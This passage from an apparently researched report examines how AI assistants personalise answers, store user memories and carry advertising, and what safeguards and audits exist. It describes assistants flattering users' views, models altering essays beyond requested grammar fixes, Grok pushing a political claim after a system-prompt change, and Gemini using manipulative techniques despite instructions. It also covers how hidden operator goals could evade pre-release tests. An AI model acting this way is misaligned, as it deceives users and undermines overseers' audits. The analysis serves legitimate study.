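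Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all, and the rest had it write much of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while the light users' essays were about as varied as those written without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

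People chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have cared less about the topic to begin with. A second test avoids this problem by having three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction.

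This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model reversed this, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edited essays tended to favour the cars, so a model's influence doesn't always lead to neutrality.

Earlier studies had similar findings. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT helped each person produce more ideas but made the group's ideas more similar, because it suggested much the same things to everyone.

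All of this evidence concerns what people write. Someone who submits a neutral essay may still have a firm opinion, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether participants' own views on money and happiness had changed.

### How both can happen at once

The same kind of training can lead an assistant to give everyone similar answers and to agree with each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on everyone's pooled preferences produces answers for an average user who doesn't exist. This gives the model a standard way of answering, and if raters also like agreement, the model learns to adjust that standard answer to whatever it can tell about the user.

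A small example with invented numbers shows the result. Place political views on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and suppose that an assistant's standard answer is at 4. When it knows the user's view, it moves halfway towards it:

answer = 4 + 0.5 × (user's view − 4)

Suppose a user whose view is at 2 on an opinion scale gets an answer at 3, and a user at 8 gets an answer at 6. Both answers are closer to the user's own view than the standard answer is, so each user feels that the assistant agrees with them. But the answers are only 3 points apart, while the users are 6 points apart, so if both users moved towards their answers, their views would become more alike.

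The 0.5 is how strongly the assistant adapts to the user. At 0, everyone gets the same answer, and at 1, everyone gets their own opinion back. Above 1, the assistant would exaggerate each user's view and could push people further apart. Törnberg and Schimmel's results look like partial adaptation, since the models moved a long way towards conservatives but still agreed with progressives more often.

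How much an assistant adapts to its user also depends on the task. In the essay experiment, a participant who asked for a draft without giving an opinion could only get the model's standard answer, because it had no opinion to match. Even when a model has the user's opinion to work from, it may give everyone who shares that opinion the same arguments. The Japanese voting advice depended heavily on each voter's opinion, but it still favoured one of the several parties that suited left-leaning voters.

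### The missing long trial

Nobody has run a long trial that measures both the range of views people encounter through an assistant and the range they come to hold. Eder and colleagues measured opinions, but only over a few minutes. Jain and colleagues followed real use for two weeks, but studied the models' answers, not whether the students' opinions changed. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues was long enough to be informative, but its covert assistant argued against each user's position, whereas a filter bubble would reinforce it.

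A trial of whether assistants reinforce their users' beliefs would need to randomly vary how much information an assistant has about its users and how readily it agrees with them. It would also need a group that uses no assistant, because even an unpersonalised one may draw people towards its standard answers. Researchers would have to record which arguments each person saw and survey their opinions on many issues. They would then check whether individuals had become more extreme and whether the whole group had become more alike, because the average opinion could stay the same in either case.

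## What assistants in use know about people, and how they carry advertising

While experiments show what an assistant could do to its users, records of assistants in everyday use show what companies already know about people, how they earn money from that knowledge, and whether any assistant has pushed a political message. These records can't show how much an assistant changed anyone's opinions or purchases, because they include no comparable group of users whose assistant had no profile of them or carried no advertising.

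### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT keeps short notes about its users, such as "User is learning Python". Users can read and delete their own notes, but outsiders normally can't see them. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eighty ChatGPT users requested their records under this law and donated them to the researchers.

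The team recruited these volunteers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only regular users with at least 100 conversations. Nearly three-quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and people with embarrassing records may have preferred not to share them.

Sixty-five of the 80 users had notes, 2,050 in total, and ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. The researchers counted a note as requested if the user's message contained a word such as "remember" or "save", which was true of only 84 notes. This method would miss requests worded differently, but larger collections give similar results. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, reports the same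 of 99.4% of 12,112 notes from 766 users.

OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but that it is trained not to store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. The saved notes don't fully match that policy. Dash and colleagues found that 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names or details of someone's economic situation. About 7% contained data that the GDPR specially protects, which includes data on health, religion and political views. Health was the most common of these categories, and 35% of participants had a note about it.

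GPT-4o classified the notes and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100, so these percentages are approximate.

The researchers also report that 52% of the notes contained psychological information. Much of this is probably less intrusive than it sounds, because almost three-quarters of these notes recorded "desires", a category that covers preferences and goals as well as deep wishes. Emotions appeared in 14% and beliefs in 11%. But some notes were very personal, including one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A salesperson would also find goals more useful than passing moods, because goals last longer and show what a person might pay for.

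When GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from what the user had said, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o didn't have access to. This test is a better guide to accuracy than the figure in the paper's summary, which says that 84% of the notes were "directly grounded in user context". That figure measures the overlap between the words in the notes and the words in the user's whole history, which included earlier notes.

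Garimella estimates that about 65% of the notes record nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But 5.8% identified somebody other than the user, such as a child or a colleague, who had no way of knowing about the note. Among 577 users with at least three notes, 78 showed signs of relying on ChatGPT for financial advice and 64 for medical advice. Garimella had GPT-5 label the notes and describes the analysis as a first pass, so the smaller figures in particular need checking.

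An operator who wanted to exploit users could learn from such notes what people want and who tends to follow the assistant's advice. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as further sources that ChatGPT can use, depending on the user's plan and region.

### Guessing politics from ordinary writing

An assistant can also infer things that users never tell it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats from people's posts on other subjects. The researchers used posts by 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party, and by about 2,000 users of the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers chose people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic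 community.

For each text, the model guessed the writer's party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the guesses for each writer, counting only those with the highest confidence. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores, which reflect both missed and mistaken identifications. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect record 1.

| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
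|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A person's texts on non-political topics | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A person's texts on politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A single text reveals little about its writer's political views, but a collection is likely to include a few texts that reveal them. Posts about religion, economics or health were more revealing than posts about sport, music or films. Some words without an obvious political meaning, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", also helped to identify the writer's views. The result held under stricter filters meant to remove hidden political content.

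The test was easier than the task a company would face. Everyone in it belonged to one of two parties, and the Reddit users were partisans popular with their own side, whereas many real users are moderate or uninterested in politics. People also write differently in a public argument than when they ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet. Jain and colleagues had models infer students' politics from real chatbot conversations, and one model did much better than another.

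On the other hand, GPT-4o is now an old model, and a commercial assistant may have years of conversations to work from. Even at the best score for non-political texts, roughly one person in five would be assigned to the wrong political side. A campaign that relied on such guesses would send many people a message written for their opponents.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Less than 200 days later, the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, advertising was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

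According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI also says it doesn't show them in temporary chats or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Each advertisement is labelled and appears below ChatGPT's answer. In October, the company began testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

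The choice of advertisement can depend on several kinds of information:

| Information | When OpenAI may use it |
|---|---|
| The current conversation, general location and language | Whenever the user's plan includes advertisements |
| Past chats and memory | If the user's settings allow both personalised advertisements and the use of memory for them |
| Advertisements the user has clicked or hidden | If personalised advertisements are on |
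| The advertiser's description of suitable conversations | If the advertiser supplies one |
| The advertiser's list of email addresses, phone numbers or device identifiers | If the list is large enough |

Users can turn personalisation off, but will still see advertisements based on the current conversation. OpenAI doesn't yet offer personalised advertisements in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). On the day OpenAI opened direct sales to advertisers across Europe, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the company would ask users to opt in before personalisation began.

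If several advertisements are suitable, OpenAI holds an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. In the usual version of such an auction, software multiplies each bid by an estimate of how relevant the advertisement is to the user, and the advertisement with the highest result wins.

In an invented example, a mattress company bids $5 per click and has a relevance of 0.4, which gives it a score of 2.0. A pillow company bids $3, but its relevance of 0.8 gives it a score of 2.4, so it wins. It pays just enough to match the mattress company's score, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click.

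OpenAI earns money from a pay-per-click advertisement only when someone clicks it, so it profits from predicting what each person wants. Past chats and memory help it do this, which gives them commercial value even if no advertiser sees them. The company therefore has a reason to learn more about its users, but it doesn't need to slant the assistant's answers to profit this way.

### The promise to keep advertising out of answers

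OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they "run on separate systems from our chat model", and that advertisers can't shape or rank what it writes. It also says that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories or name, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But when personalisation is on, ChatGPT's tailored answers are among the information used to select advertisements.

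If OpenAI keeps this promise, its advertising will be very different from that of the assistants that changed people's choices most in the shopping experiments. Those assistants promoted products within their answers.

Anyone can check that an advertisement is labelled and appears below the answer, but checking that the answer is impartial is much harder, because an assistant can favour a company without saying anything false. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay from early 2026, notes that many users already believed they had seen paid recommendations in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had not yet started testing advertising, so this belief is poor evidence of paid recommendations, but it does suggest that users have trouble telling ordinary recommendations from sponsored ones.

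A newer advertising format is closer to what the experiments tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user click on an advertisement to chat with an assistant sponsored by the business. According to OpenAI's help page, an advertiser sees only the messages a user sends it through an advertisement, so the business would have no access to the user's stored profile. The user also chooses to start the conversation and can see who sponsors it. But an openly sponsored assistant can still persuade, and in the e-book experiment, labels on sponsored products made little difference to what people chose.

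OpenAI has already relaxed its rules on advertising near sensitive subjects. It states on its help page that advertisements can't appear near personal health, mental health or politics. But in April it stopped blocking them by default in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. The publication cites a test by the marketing software company SE Ranking, in which ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.7% of commercial prompts about healthcare, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode.

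The two statements can both be true, because a question about buying vitamins may reveal nothing about the user's own health. But the boundary is hard to draw, and OpenAI can change it. In its *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November 2026, OpenAI promises safeguards based on the content and context of a conversation.

### Targeting by email address and phone number

Advertisers can also supply their own information about people. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) examined the system by buying two advertisements. Cox used both to tell users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats, with a link to an article on the subject, and asked OpenAI to show the advertisements to people discussing privacy or current technology.

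The advertising system also had an option to target people from a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which are codes assigned to individual phones. OpenAI compares the list with its users' accounts. Cox did not try this on real people, and says in a newsletter published the same day that the test used nobody's personal data. The investigation therefore shows that the option exists, but not how accurate it is.

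OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 people on an advertiser's list to match ChatGPT users before the advertiser can direct a campaign at them. The same minimum applies if the advertiser wants to bid more for people on the list, up to ten times the normal bid. Advertisers can't see who matched or pick out individuals. OpenAI told Cox that being on a list isn't enough to make an advertisement appear, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. It didn't answer when Cox asked whether it scrambles raw addresses and numbers on arrival, as Meta does.

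The minimum of 25,000 people makes it hard to single out one person, but a list that size could still consist of the customers of one chain of clinics or the members of one large organisation. Advertisers can use smaller lists to exclude people. In principle, a dishonest advertiser could use one to hide a misleading advertisement from journalists or regulators, if it had the addresses they use for ChatGPT.

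This kind of targeting is common in online advertising, as Cox acknowledges, but ChatGPT's users may not expect it. OpenAI's help page for users mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining that these can include uploaded lists.

OpenAI can also learn what some users do on other websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced the process on a phone. ChatGPT creates an identifier tied to the user's account and stores it in the browser. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT can put OpenAI's code on their websites. When the user visits one of these sites, the code sends OpenAI the identifier and details of the page, such as the product on display. Buchodi counted 936 advertisers' versions of this code across 1,029 web addresses.

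The test shows that OpenAI can connect this browsing to a ChatGPT account, but not that it uses the data to choose advertisements. The code's stated purpose is to tell advertisers how many people bought something or signed up after seeing an advertisement. These counts are weak evidence of persuasion, because some of the buyers would have bought the product anyway.

### Other companies' assistants

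Other companies put advertising in their assistants before OpenAI did. According to the Schneier on Security essay, the AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later. By early 2026, ads were also appearing in Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and increasingly in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine.

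Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Even if the assistant itself shows no advertisements, a user could therefore see advertisements on those platforms based on what they told it. Anthropic, which earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant Claude free of advertising.

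Such commitments can change when a company needs money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling". The Schneier on Security essay predicts that AI companies will follow search engines and social networks, which it argues came to serve advertisers at their users' expense. The growth of ChatGPT's advertising supports its prediction about incentives, but its further claim that companies will profit from manipulating their users remains a forecast.

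### Grok and South Africa

The clearest known case of an assistant pushing a political claim on its users is still from May 2025, when Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. Its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke its internal policies, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and stop employees from changing them without a review.

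If that explanation is right, one person with access to the system prompt could change what an assistant told people across a whole platform without retraining the model. That person didn't need to know anything about the users, who received the same claim whatever their views, so the episode is evidence of how easily someone inside a company can steer an assistant, but not of personalised persuasion. Nobody measured whether it changed any user's opinion of South Africa.

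A company that wanted to steer its users would probably choose a subject in which it has an interest. The policy in Velez and colleagues' trial was universal basic income, and they point out that Altman chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that studies it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. This is a possible motive, but they offer no evidence that OpenAI has acted on it.

Political campaigns can't openly buy their way into ChatGPT at present, because OpenAI doesn't allow political advertising there.

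### How often people ask about politics

An operator who wanted to influence an election through ordinary conversations would have few direct opportunities. In Anthropic's figures from October 2026, about 0.51% of conversations with Claude in the United States concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. The first figure is close to the 0.7% that Velez and colleagues found on their platform.

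On a service with 100 million conversations a week, even 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for voting advice. The people asking would also be unusually open to influence, since they have asked for an opinion and may not have made up their minds. Claude's users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Grok. A conversation about rents or hospital bills can also affect someone's vote without mentioning an election.

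## Safeguards in the assistant's design and in its users' hands

Researchers have proposed safeguards for almost every step from profiling a user to lastingly changing their mind. Some limit what an assistant learns about the user or how it may use that information. Others prepare users for attempts to persuade them, or let outsiders check the assistant's answers. An honest operator could adopt nearly all of these safeguards, but some would do little against an operator with a hidden aim.

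### Features that users can inspect and switch off

FaST scores answers on features described in plain words, such as how much humour they contain. In their ethical statement, which also warns of misuse, Thonet and colleagues propose telling users which features shape the assistant's answers, and suggest that users could opt out of any they are uncomfortable with. This isn't possible with a conventional reward model, because nobody can read the reasons for its scores from its internal numbers.

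Opting out of a feature would be easy at the scoring stage, because setting its weight to zero removes it from the user's scores. But FaST then trains the assistant on the highest-scoring answers, so the developer would have to retrain it whenever a user changed a setting. The paper's experiments used only invented users, so they can't show whether real people would read such a list or use the switches.

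If the operator is honest, the list could expose unintended problems. For example, if one feature were "how far the answer agrees with the user", a high weight would show users that they had been rewarding flattery. However, FaST finds its features from differences between the answers in its questionnaire, so this feature would appear only if some of those answers were more agreeable than others.

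The list offers much less protection against an operator with an undisclosed aim. In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, the user liked directness and mildly disliked jargon, and the operator secretly added 0.5 to the sponsored answer's score. The table shows what happens if the user can switch off either feature.

| Switched off | Score of the honest answer | Score of the sponsored answer |
|---|---|---|
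| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Jargon | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Directness | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The sponsored answer wins every time, even though everything on the user's list is true. One way to check for bias is to turn off every listed feature, as in the last row. The scores should then be equal, so if the assistant still keeps favouring one company, something else must be influencing it. The cause could be a hidden bonus or an unintended tendency of the underlying model, such as the preference for well-known brands that Zac and Gal found.

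An operator could also hide the aim inside a listed feature. For example, it could alter the instructions that FaST's rating model follows so that the sponsor's answers score higher for "directness". Or it could put the aim in the system prompt, which the feature list doesn't cover.

### Limits on what an assistant may adapt to

A different approach is to restrict what an assistant may personalise. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed a framework with three tiers of rules:

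- **Tier One** bans answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that supplies the model must enforce these bans for everyone.
- **Tier Two** contains rules that the model's supplier, or a company that builds a product on the model, chooses for itself. One example is a requirement to present several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether cannabis should be legal.
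- **Tier Three** contains the user's own preferences.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. A user could ask for a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not for one that explains how to make bombs. If a company adopted the rule about several viewpoints, the assistant would have to follow it even for users who wanted to hear only their own side. This would help prevent filter bubbles.

The framework mainly restrains users and the companies that build on someone else's model. It does little to restrain the model's supplier, which could choose not to ban covert persuasion. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they at best assume suppliers will act in good faith, and at worst assume that regulators will step in. They also point out that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run a freely available model without these rules.

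Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that the safeguards on personalisation should depend on the kind of information used. An assistant could often adapt safely to a user's preferred tone, length, format and terminology, but it would need stronger consent, transparency and deletion controls before using inferences about politics, religion, health, emotional state or vulnerability. The paper doesn't test this approach.

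Zhou and colleagues' main technical idea is to apply the most important rules before ranking the answers. If a system only subtracts points for exploiting a user's health worries, an answer that does so can still rank first if it is pleasing enough in other ways. Removing every answer that breaks the rule before ranking prevents this. But the system has to recognise when a rule applies, and they accept that it could mistake a risky request for a harmless one, or refuse harmless requests because a rule is too broad.

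The evidence also casts doubt on treating tone as low-risk. In the four-week trial that varied warmth and memory, a warmer tone made people much more attached to the assistant, while memory had little effect. A seller could also profit from knowing a user's ordinary goals and tastes, which are neither matters of style nor obviously sensitive.

### Control over memory

Deleting one of ChatGPT's notes stops the assistant from using it in later conversations, but related notes may reveal the same thing. *InferPriv* (2026) tested this by removing mentions of a sensitive personal attribute, such as having type 1 diabetes, from the stored notes, or replacing them with neutral wording, while keeping the surrounding details. The assistant's replies still gave away enough for someone to infer the attribute.

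An assistant with an empty memory can still infer personal details from what a user types. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT to draft a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. From this request alone, a model could plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool to keep ChatGPT from creating sensitive notes. It predicts what ChatGPT might note down from a message, warns the user if this would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

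The tool runs on a freely available language model. The researchers tried two versions, one retrained on about 87 examples and one given ten examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers compared the predicted notes with ChatGPT's real ones and rated them highly similar in 78% of cases for the retrained version and 84% for the version with examples in its prompt.

They then tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a note. GPT-4o judged the new wording more private than the original in 94% of cases for the retrained version and in all cases for the other. The researchers judged ChatGPT's answers to the reworded messages to be still as useful in 87% of cases for the retrained version and 91% for the other.

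These results are promising, but the sample is small and the privacy test is lenient, since a message can be more private than the original and still reveal a lot. The test also compared only the wording of the messages and did not check whether ChatGPT would still have saved a note. *Beyond PII* (2025) used a stricter test, which checked whether a model could still infer the personal information from a rewritten text. ChatGPT's rewrites worked best but succeeded for only 50% of the texts. In one failure, ChatGPT replaced "Munich Residenz" with "famous palace" but left in a ghost story about an executed monarch, which still revealed the location.

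Rewording also makes answers less useful when the personal details matter. Someone who asks about their symptoms, for example, will get worse advice if they leave out their age and medical history. And users must trust whoever runs the tool, because every message passes through it before reaching ChatGPT.

Limiting what an assistant remembers protects users' privacy more clearly than it protects them from persuasion. In the British political experiments, giving the AI information about participants barely made it more persuasive, so withholding that information would have prevented little of the persuasion. Limiting memory might help more against an assistant that used months of conversations to find a person's weaknesses, but no experiment has tested such an assistant.

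### Warning people about AI persuasion

A warning tries to make users harder to persuade without changing the assistant. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

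In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the participant's position. A randomly chosen group saw the warning before the conversation, and in the second experiment a third group also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue for.

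Across both experiments combined, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4). This suggests a shift of roughly four points without a warning, so the percentage seems to come mainly from conversations that had a modest effect to begin with. It is less certain that a warning would also halve a shift of 15 or 20 points.

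Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference. The reduction was 3.5 points with this information and 3.2 without it, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. If the general warning works as well, it would be much easier to use, because whoever issues it wouldn't need to know what a particular assistant will argue for.

The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall, which is encouraging because a warning that put people off all AI advice would also make them miss good advice. But the researchers measured opinions immediately after one conversation, so we don't know whether people would remember the warning a month later, or start to ignore it if they saw it every day. Warnings may also work less well for shopping. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had little effect on what participants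 chose.

### When a warning protects a mistaken belief

Warnings can also make people resist correct information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, which was instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to persuade them of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation.

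Beforehand, one group saw no message and another read that AI systems may have biases despite their makers' efforts. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. One of these two groups also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

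Without a message, people's agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, so the message reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The version without Altman reduced it by 23%. Without a message, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% with the strongest message. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

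People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more, so they evidently didn't just stop paying attention. They also became slightly less trusting of AI chatbots and less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

The messages worked on supporters of both parties, even though the two sides read opposite accounts of the same chatbot. The researchers used only true facts and real photographs, but chose them to suit each reader. A politician or rival company could do the same to discredit an assistant that was telling the truth. People need discernment, which means resisting misleading arguments more than accurate ones. Neither experiment tested for this by showing warned participants both kinds of argument.

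A general warning worked in Orchinik and Rand's study but not in DiGiuseppe and Robison's, possibly because the warnings differed in content. Orchinik and Rand's warning described AI that someone had told to manipulate people, while the other described accidental bias that developers were trying to fix. People may be more wary of a hidden motive than of an honest mistake. But one study concerned political opinions and the other economic facts, so the wording may not be the reason.

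Longer training can help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, which made them less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic scenarios. They also scored higher on AI literacy, but neither this nor their trust in AI explained why they were harder to persuade. A school that tests only pupils' knowledge of AI might therefore misjudge whether its lessons protect them.

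None of these experiments varied whether the AI knew anything about the participant, so they don't show whether warnings work equally well against personalised persuasion. An operator with a hidden aim would have no reason to display a warning, so the warning would have to come from a third party, such as a school or news organisation.

### Comparing answers across users and over time

Auditors can look for hidden bias without access to an assistant's code or system prompt by comparing its answers to the same questions from users with different profiles. They need to use questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the profile, such as which of two investment funds has lower fees, rather than which party to vote for.

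Zhou and colleagues propose a related test for requests where the context should change the response. For example, summarising a document may be harmless if the user owns it but not if it contains someone else's private data. An audit using both kinds of question could catch assistants that adapt when they shouldn't or fail to when they should.

An assistant's wording varies from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of answers reveals little about whether it treats two users differently. To test whether an assistant describes a policy more favourably to younger users, an auditor can ask many different questions about the policy, each once for a younger user and once for an older one. A judge who doesn't know which answer went to whom then picks the more favourable answer in each pair. If the assistant treats both users alike, the judge should pick the younger user's answer about half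 the time.

The table shows how many pairs the auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| How often the younger user's answer is more favourable | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the size of the bias an audit is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of pairs it needs, so an audit can find a large bias with relatively few answers but needs thousands to find a subtle one. These figures leave out ties. If the judge can't choose in a third of the pairs, the auditor needs 50% more pairs. An auditor who compares many kinds of user also needs a stricter standard for each comparison, because 20 comparisons with a 5% risk of a false alarm each would produce one false alarm on average.

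Comparing the answers that different users receive can't reveal a bias that affects everyone equally. Grok made its claims about South Africa to users whatever their views, so the answers they received would have matched. To detect such a bias, auditors have to repeat the same questions over time or compare several companies' assistants. Neither method is conclusive, because an ordinary update can also change an assistant's answers. If an operator changes the system prompt for only a week, the auditor has to collect enough answers within that week.

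Direct questions may also fail to expose an assistant that waits for a natural opening to raise a subject. In the eight-week trial, the assistant with secret instructions raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who imitated ordinary use would need about 5,600 conversations to see the subject come up 190 times.

### Why private memories make auditing harder

Auditors can't easily write months of realistic conversations for each user they invent. Real conversation histories belong to the users, and companies keep them in their own systems. The files that ChatGPT users donated to Dash and colleagues show what the assistant had stored, but researchers can't use them to rerun a person's account with one fact changed.

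Volunteers could instead put an auditor's questions to their own assistants, once with memory on and once with it off. The auditor could then compare each person's two sets of answers without reading the assistant's notes about them. However, the questions might end up in the assistant's memory and affect later answers. Volunteers may also differ from the people a dishonest operator would target.

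Kirk and colleagues point out that a personalised assistant changes with each user's feedback and differs from one user to the next, so testing one version reveals little about the others. FaST would make testing harder in one respect, because each user's version could run on their own device. This protects users' data from the company, but leaves auditors with no single assistant to examine.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

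Developers can test a model and fix problems before releasing it. The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind are the most detailed example here, and the researchers explain the methods behind results that the company published with Gemini 3 Pro. The conversations covered public policy, investments and food supplements. The researchers looked for eight manipulative techniques, including false promises, social pressure and invented urgency.

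They also measured what people did, by asking them to sign a petition, invest part of a bonus or give some of it up for a trial of a supplement. (The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

Gemini influenced people most in the investment task and least in the health task. When it had a secret goal about supplements but no instruction to manipulate, it was less likely to strengthen people's existing preferences than the one-sided information cards given to the control group. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, Britain and the United States. A model that seems safe when it discusses health with Americans could therefore be much more persuasive about money, or in another country.

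In conversations about public policy, Gemini sometimes used manipulative techniques even when researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information. But counting these techniques is a poor way to measure danger. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't establish cause, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. However, a company could lower its count by removing appeals to fear without making its model less persuasive.

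The researchers also ran some of the conversations with simulated users, and the model used manipulative techniques more often than it did with real people. This suggests that tests without human participants, though cheaper, can misrepresent how a model behaves in use.

Such tests show what a model will do if someone gives it a hidden goal, but they don't show whether anyone has given it one. An operator's model could pass every test, and the operator could then add the goal to the system prompt after release. Akbulut and colleagues also leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, so their large set of experiments doesn't test the danger that Thonet and colleagues warned about.

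## Company rules and law

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the operator wanting to be honest. Laws also bind operators that don't, but legislators wrote most of the relevant ones for advertisements, social networks or search engines, so whether a law covers an assistant often depends on how it defines its terms. Some laws limit what a company may do with a person's profile, and others limit hidden or manipulative persuasion, whether or not it is personalised.

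### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright. The ban on manipulation is in Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes in part. It applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
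- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion clause bans harmful exploitation of a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

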